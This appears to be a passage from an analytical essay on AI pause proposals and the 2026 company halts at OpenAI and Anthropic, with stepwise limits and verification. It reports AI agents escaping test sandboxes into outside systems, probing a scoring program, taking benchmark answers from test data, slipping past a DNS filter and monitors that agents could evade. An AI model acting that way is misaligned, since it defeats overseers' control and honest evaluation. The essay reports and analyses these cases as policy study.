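They mainly reply that the length is intentional. They want the halt to last as long as alignment takes, and if superintelligence could kill everyone, lifting the halt too early would be far worse than lifting it too late. They also point out that the halt wouldn't take away the AI people use now.

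This is a good answer to someone who thinks decades are too long whatever the risk, but it doesn't help someone who accepts a long pause and wants to know how to tell when to end it. A fixed review date would help a little, because governments would have to defend each extension in public. Raising the compute limit in stages, as Finke suggests, would help more, because governments could correct a small mistake before taking the next step.

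### Rival states

MIRI estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the new department took 18 months to open and write its rules, a Chinese company that started six months behind and kept up its pace would be a year ahead when American companies restarted. Some American researchers might also move abroad to continue their work.

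Even if the United States and China paused together, Scher and colleagues expect that without global enforcement, the next closest developer would catch up within a couple of years.

Amodei regards this as a decisive objection because he thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He favours holding talks with China on AI safety while continuing to limit chip exports.

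One practical reply from supporters of a pause is that governments can stop together. Sanders and Casar's bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere. But its pause would begin at once, whether or not any other country had agreed. Delaying the pause until China accepted similar limits would make the bill less vulnerable to this objection, but it would also give China a say in whether the pause ever began.

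The other reply is that building superintelligence first is no advantage if nobody can control it. On MIRI's view, one made in California would be as deadly as one made in Beijing. Whether the winner of the race would stay in control is probably the most important disagreement between the two sides, and counting chips or comparing the speed of Chinese and American companies can't settle it.

The objection is therefore strong against a long pause by one country, unless that country thinks AI will escape its builders' control. It is much weaker against an agreement that covers every serious developer and has reliable inspections.

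### Lost benefits

Amodei trained as a biologist and went into AI because he thought it would be the best way to speed up the search for treatments. On that view, a halt of several decades would leave many people to die of diseases that better AI could have helped cure. It might also make the world less safe, because he expects well-built AI to be one of the best defences against AI that is built carelessly or used maliciously.

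MIRI's drafters concede that their treaty has drawbacks, including the loss of beneficial AI, losses to industry and financial markets, the end of the American lead in AI, and the risk that inspections would leak secrets. They weigh these drawbacks against a chance of extinction that many experts put at around 10 percent. They point out that governments require the nuclear industry to take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

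The comparison with nuclear power supports strict precautions but not, by itself, a halt, because most governments regulate reactors without banning them. The comparison also leaves out how quickly the risk would fall during the pause. Under the small model of a pause, a treaty that held AI back for 30 years would need alignment research to keep making useful progress for most of that time.

### Cheating

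Even governments that wanted a joint pause might not trust each other to keep it. Under MIRI's proposed treaty, inspectors would have physical access to AI chips so they could tell whether someone was training a new model or running an existing one. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

That limit looks fairly strict for a single group of chips. At half their theoretical peak speed for low-precision arithmetic, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so a forbidden training run of 10^24 operations would take them two years. But they could finish a run of 10^22 operations, the threshold for requiring approval, in about a week. If someone could link 100 such groups over the internet without losing much speed, the two-year run would also take about a week. The chips would cost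 $50 million, which is very little for a government. In practice the links would slow training, though engineers have been getting better at training models across distant sites.

Research is harder to police than chips, because a mathematician can improve a training method with a whiteboard. Each improvement reduces the hidden hardware someone needs to cheat. Scher and colleagues admit that progress in AI could make their proposed agreement less effective. They also expect verification to get harder the longer governments wait, as chips spread and more companies learn to make them.

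They reply that inspections would be only one source of evidence. Governments could also track chips through the supply chain, look for unusual electricity use, listen to whistleblowers and use their own spies. The United States and China could each check independently. A secret project would have to evade all of these at once, and a large one would need thousands of expensive, specialised chips. This reply is convincing for projects on the scale of today's frontier models, but less so for a small project that benefits from ten years of better methods.

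How much cheating matters depends on what the pause is for. Governments could tolerate a few small violations if the aim is to slow most development while researchers work on safety. But if a single hidden project could produce a superintelligence that kills everyone, inspectors would need to find every hidden project.

### Amodei's case against any pause

In November 2026 Amodei wrote that pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable", though he does want developers to slow down. He opposes stopping because of rivalry, the benefits that would be lost, and his belief that people can build AI safely.

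He thinks the chance that developing AI leads to disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, what safeguards they add, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the comparison to rolling dice, where the odds are fixed. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, though never zero.

There is a good case that a pause is not politically feasible at the moment. MIRI itself says that the political will for its proposed treaty does not exist, and the American government opposes even licensing. But political will can change faster than technology, particularly after an accident, which is why MIRI wants a draft ready in advance.

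The claim about safety is harder to judge. In Amodei's view, a pause would give up large benefits to avoid a danger that careful developers could mostly avoid anyway, while Scher and colleagues think nobody yet knows how to be careful enough. Recent evidence supports Scher and colleagues on the current state of safety methods, though it doesn't show that better methods are decades away. OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox in July, and METR could not get a reliable measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol.

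Amodei also runs Anthropic, which would have to stop under a pause. That doesn't make him wrong, and he supports legal limits that would bind Anthropic too. He adds that if the company ever came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop", but Anthropic itself would make that decision.

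## Company pauses and the stepwise limits proposed in 2026

No government has paused frontier AI development, but companies have paused parts of their own work. In 2023, Anthropic promised to stop if its safeguards fell behind, but it withdrew the promise in February 2026. Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI halted some of their training anyway. On 30 November, the leaders of both companies proposed limits for the whole industry.

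### The promise to stop

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required stronger safeguards at each level. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* says the central promise was that if tests showed a model was too risky, Anthropic would not release it until it had sufficient protections. The company also promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up.

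A month later OpenAI said it was writing its own policy. OpenAI and Microsoft already had a joint board that approved the release of models above a certain capability level, but the board did not decide which models to train.

Anthropic's promise combined review with a pause. The company would test its models one at a time, but a bad enough result would halt all its more powerful models, including any that would have turned out to be safe.

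In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, defended responsible scaling policies in a LessWrong post called *RSPs are pauses done right*. He argued that a pause needs a clear condition for resuming. A scaling policy specifies which abilities require a halt and which safeguards end it, so he thought companies could agree to it before anything dangerous exists, and governments could later make it compulsory. Siméon Campos of SaferAI replied with *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. He wrote that in established risk management, a company first states how much risk it will accept, then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and that the AI companies had skipped both steps. He also thought the word "responsible" made rough promises sound like a finished safety system.

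Hubinger was right that these policies set a condition for lifting a pause, which the open letter of March 2023 had left vague. But each company wrote its own condition, ran its own tests and could change either. Campos's complaint that the policies didn't state risk levels has also held up well, judging by the grades SaferAI later gave the companies.

Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, defended the commitments in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), while accepting that they were vague and poorly justified. He wanted companies to release an early version of their safety practices and keep improving it, as they do with products, because researchers might need decades to understand AI risk properly. He suggested that critics focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their policies and whether they resolve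 the open questions they list.

A revision can also weaken a promise. In 2023, Anthropic said it would define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. According to Obsolete, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025 without the detailed "warning sign" tests it had promised to write first. Anthropic answered that a 2024 revision had replaced that commitment and that its current policy contained general capability thresholds for ASL-4. Anthropic's main list of changes did not mention the dropped commitment, although a marked-up copy linked on the same page did, so Karnofsky's approach works only if somebody outside the company reads the marked-up copies.

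### Anthropic withdraws its pause pledge

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and dropped the pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's main reason was that if careful developers stop alone, less careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. It promised regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals in place of the pledge.

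Chris Painter of METR told TIME he was concerned that without fixed tripwires, danger could build up gradually and no single moment would set off an alarm. Making a pause depend on a lead is also a problem. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months isn't a significant lead, companies will rarely meet the condition, especially when the race is closest.

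Anthropic's reason is still serious. In the small model of a pause, rivals who continue can halve the time for which stopping is worthwhile. But the company already knew about rivals when it made the promise in 2023.

### The Hugging Face incident and the August pause

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents broke out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face and four services that OpenAI has not named. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* reports that agents also sacrificed copies of themselves so that the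 group could succeed. In *The Defender’s Window*, OpenAI's president, Brockman, admitted that the company had underestimated what its models could do to real systems.

Shortly afterwards OpenAI found early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both events as reasons for several halts:

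- Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet.
- It paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.
- It held back its largest planned RL run for longer.

Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then decided job by job what could restart, giving priority to safety research. Within a few weeks, its category-level pause had become something like a prohibition with permits. A government would probably need months to make the same change.

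OpenAI's conditions for restarting were loose. Before the largest run, it wanted to strengthen its research environments, monitor more of its models' activity, and collect "more evidence of alignment", but it did not say how much evidence would be enough, and it judged the result itself. The new monitoring was still a substantive change, since it used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the models it covered.

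OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August, apparently after it was over. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, the company published a technical report on the attack on 26 August, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their own investigation. Both reports dealt with what had gone wrong in July. On 28 August OpenAI started its largest run. On 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had indeed reached the Critical level, which means that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

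According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting its framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's thresholds, most of which dated from 2023. A company that rewrites its rules just as a model reaches the top level could be learning from experience or loosening them to accommodate the model. The changes OpenAI described in August all added requirements, which favours the first explanation.

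The episode also gives some support to Hubinger's side of the 2023 debate, since a capability threshold that OpenAI had written in advance helped slow the company down. But the first halt came straight after the attack, before OpenAI had determined that Astra might be Critical, so an accident contributed at least as much to the slowdown as the threshold did.

### The September pause and how it ended

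A smaller escape led to the next halt. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run had to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using an offline copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that the search tool returned irrelevant results, so the agent tried to query other search engines directly, and failed. The agent then inferred that the task came from BrowseComp, a public test of web searching, downloaded the test's data from the offline copy, and looked there for the answer. It also found a gap in the filter on the domain name system, which translates website names into network addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot. It sent the chatbot at least 20 queries, including one about the capital of France, according to Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026).

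OpenAI stopped that run and said it would not resume training that model. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It did not say which models these were or how long the pause might last. Work on weaker models could presumably continue.

The conditions for resuming were clearer than in August. OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and do more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The company admitted that its safety case for the run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitors would detect any attempt that succeeded.

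The pause ended on 1 October, 11 days after the escape. OpenAI did not publicly announce that training had restarted until 23 October, three weeks later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before restarting, the company had set teams of its own agents to attack the research systems. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, partly through previously unknown flaws in widely used software. OpenAI patched the flaws they found and barred frontier training from the internet.

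OpenAI's condition required it to finish a test but not to get a favourable result, and the results were mixed. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That is a much weaker claim than that no route existed. It may be as much as anyone can honestly claim about a large network, but OpenAI chose this standard and judged that it had met it. The company published a summary of its findings, and no outside assessment of the repaired system appeared before training resumed.

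Sydney von Arx, founder of the AI safety organisation Nightingale, had asked in Exame whether OpenAI would patch the problem or find its root cause. OpenAI did more than patch one filter, and it improved the container, but it is much less clear that anyone understood why the agent had tried to get out. According to IANS, the reward signal in the training run had correctly penalised the agent's behaviour, and the agent did it anyway.

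The terms of an outside review over the summer show how little such a review can establish. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher into OpenAI, where they used the company's devices and had company staff with them on site. They found several weaknesses in the monitoring system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. The reviewers did not verify OpenAI's fixes and studied the system as it stood on or before 21 July, so the review could not show whether it was safe to resume in October.

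### Anthropic's halts and its delay to January

Anthropic reported similar trouble in late July, when it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Anthropic decided for itself which environments were higher risk. It continued to release products, including Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

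The company had also kept one model, Mythos, off the market from February to June. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that this had probably given up much of a lead of several months. This was a hold on a single model rather than a pause, and by Amodei's account it lost the company more time than any of the training halts.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no security incident had prompted the decision. The company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's weights. It also held back general releases of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

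UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes how Anthropic was using the time. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were making the same move. The company had fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and was training sensitive models on isolated computers. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for some of the delay.

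Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. It has not published a standard for what would satisfy it, so the condition fails on two of the four questions for a conditional pause. Opponents can't check whether the condition is met, and the company that wants to resume decides whether it is.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the delay, since the company's own documents are the only source for both the old date and the new one. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay on 26 October in its stock market prospectus, as a risk to investors. That disclosure is the best evidence that the delay was real, as Tech Trenches concedes, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

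It is hard to judge how much Anthropic gave up. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", and said American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is about a quarter of a six-month lead, or an eighth of a 12-month one. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, a six-week delay could hold back as much progress as a 12-week delay would have in 2025. The shares rose almost 16 percent that day, which suggests investors did not mind, although index funds also had to buy them.

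### Amodei's five principles

In the same essay Amodei proposed five principles for an American law. He thinks that voluntary steps by single companies are not enough.

1. Companies would assess the risks before each new training run and before using a model internally, as well as before selling it. They would also have to report serious incidents publicly.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test and audit models for dangers in biology and cybersecurity, threats to national security, and loss of control. A regulator could ban the release of a model that was too dangerous.
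3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's.
4. A company would have to wait before using a much more capable new model to help build its successors.
5. Regulators could block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The demand for an assessment before training addresses a gap in older review systems, which focused on release. The July attack happened during testing, so a review before release would have come too late to prevent it.

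Amodei also wants the federal law to be a minimum, so that states can go further in most areas. Complying with it would not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it caused through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on both points. He is less convinced that careful work can make the risks very small, and says Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz thinks even Anthropic's standards, which Amodei hopes others will copy, are badly inadequate.

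### The waiting period

The waiting period is the most novel of the five. It lasts 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposal and 14 days in Anthropic's trial. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

If each model helps build the next, a 60-day wait allows at most about six generations a year, even if AI made all the other work instant. A 90-day wait allows four, and a 14-day wait allows 26. The rule therefore has little effect while people still do much of the work and each generation takes months, but it would have a large effect if generations began to take days.

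A stepwise limit doesn't fully cap progress, because a company could keep using its previous model for research during the wait, or make each step larger. The wait is useful only if people spend it examining the new model. METR and Redwood needed three weeks to review one company's monitoring system, which would fit into a 60-day wait but not a 14-day one.

Safety research is exempt from the wait, and Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capability research. A better method for getting a model to follow instructions, for instance, might make it both safer and more useful. The distinction would be just as hard to make under a law, though an outside agency could at least settle disputed cases.

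### Limits that rise with safeguards

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published a shorter one for OpenAI that proposed two principles. The first would limit how much smarter than people superintelligence becomes, though the limits could rise as confidence in safety methods increases and human abilities grow. The second would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, based on perplexity and other evaluations.

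The limit relative to people is the more radical one. Altman and Brockman argue that people could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. A developer could therefore have to stop even after proving that its model was well behaved. It is not obvious how case-by-case review could include such a rule, because the rule depends on how far the model exceeds human understanding, not on anything it has done.

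The thresholds are more ambiguous. InfoCom reads the proposal as requiring each company to demonstrate its safeguards before its own models pass a threshold, which would make it a prohibition with permits. If the whole industry instead had to wait until someone showed that the safeguards worked, it would be a category-level pause that governments lifted in stages, much as Finke suggests for a treaty. The difference matters to rivals because, under the first reading, the company with the best safeguards could go ahead alone.

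For the first threshold, Altman and Brockman want the criteria to focus on "monitorability", which OpenAI defines in *Managing frontier AI risk* as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its plan to cheat in its reasoning is more monitorable than one that leaves it out. Monitorability would be a promising lifting condition if OpenAI set a required level, such as catching 99 of 100 planted cases of misbehaviour, but it has not proposed one.

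OpenAI has also said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. OpenAI would make the decision depend on human control and informed democratic choices. These conditions resemble the two in the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, and in both cases no particular person or body would certify that they had been met.

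### Rules for the category and rules for the model

| Proposal | What it covers | What lets work continue |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: risk assessment | Each model, before training, internal use and sale | An assessment |
| Amodei: testing and auditing | Each model | No ban from the regulator |
| Amodei: embedded evaluators | Each frontier company | Nothing stops automatically |
| Amodei: waiting period | Every much more capable new model | 60 to 90 days, unless an agency extends it |
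| Amodei: capability thresholds | Each model that reaches a threshold | Matching safety and security |
| Altman and Brockman: limit relative to people | All superintelligence | More confidence in safety methods, or greater human abilities |
| Altman and Brockman: capability thresholds | Either each company or the industry | Demonstrated safeguards |

Most of Amodei's proposals are for legally binding case-by-case review. Only the waiting period stops work regardless of a model's merits, and it stops one use of the model for a fixed time. An agency could make the wait indefinite by repeatedly extending it, so lawmakers would need to specify what the agency must find before each extension.

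Altman and Brockman's limit would apply to a whole category of AI development, but they left out most of the details a regulator would need. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not propose where to set the first limit, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if they didn't. If the limit has no number, a company could endorse the principle and keep training. Amodei gives a number for the waiting period but not for his capability thresholds.

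Amodei wants a regulator to enforce the limits, and some critics dislike that more. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it, Freedom Bunker reports. He also expects that rules only large companies can afford to follow would let those companies keep newcomers out. Amodei's exemption for smaller firms weakens this objection for now, but a start-up would lose the exemption just as it began to compete at the frontier. The complaint about officials is harder to dismiss, since a politically motivated agency could use the thresholds to favour one company.

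A speed limit on self-improvement is also hard to verify. In September Amodei had proposed the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, the American and Soviet negotiations on missiles, as a model for an agreement with China. The New Indian Express replied that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference by reading the records, so the problem is probably solvable within the United States, but it remains serious in any country that won't admit them.

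The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* had already described the plan in Amodei's September essay as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei's essay set out four possible levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. He included a joint pause as a distant option even though he opposed an immediate one.

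Domestically, voluntary pauses depend on rivals that have not joined in. While Anthropic was delaying its next model, Google released four frontier models in little more than a month, the last on 18 November. Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI keeps making expensive safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, and Anthropic's delay may last six weeks. The waiting period Amodei wants Congress to impose is longer than either, and companies would have to observe it after every major model, regardless of how cautious their competitors were.
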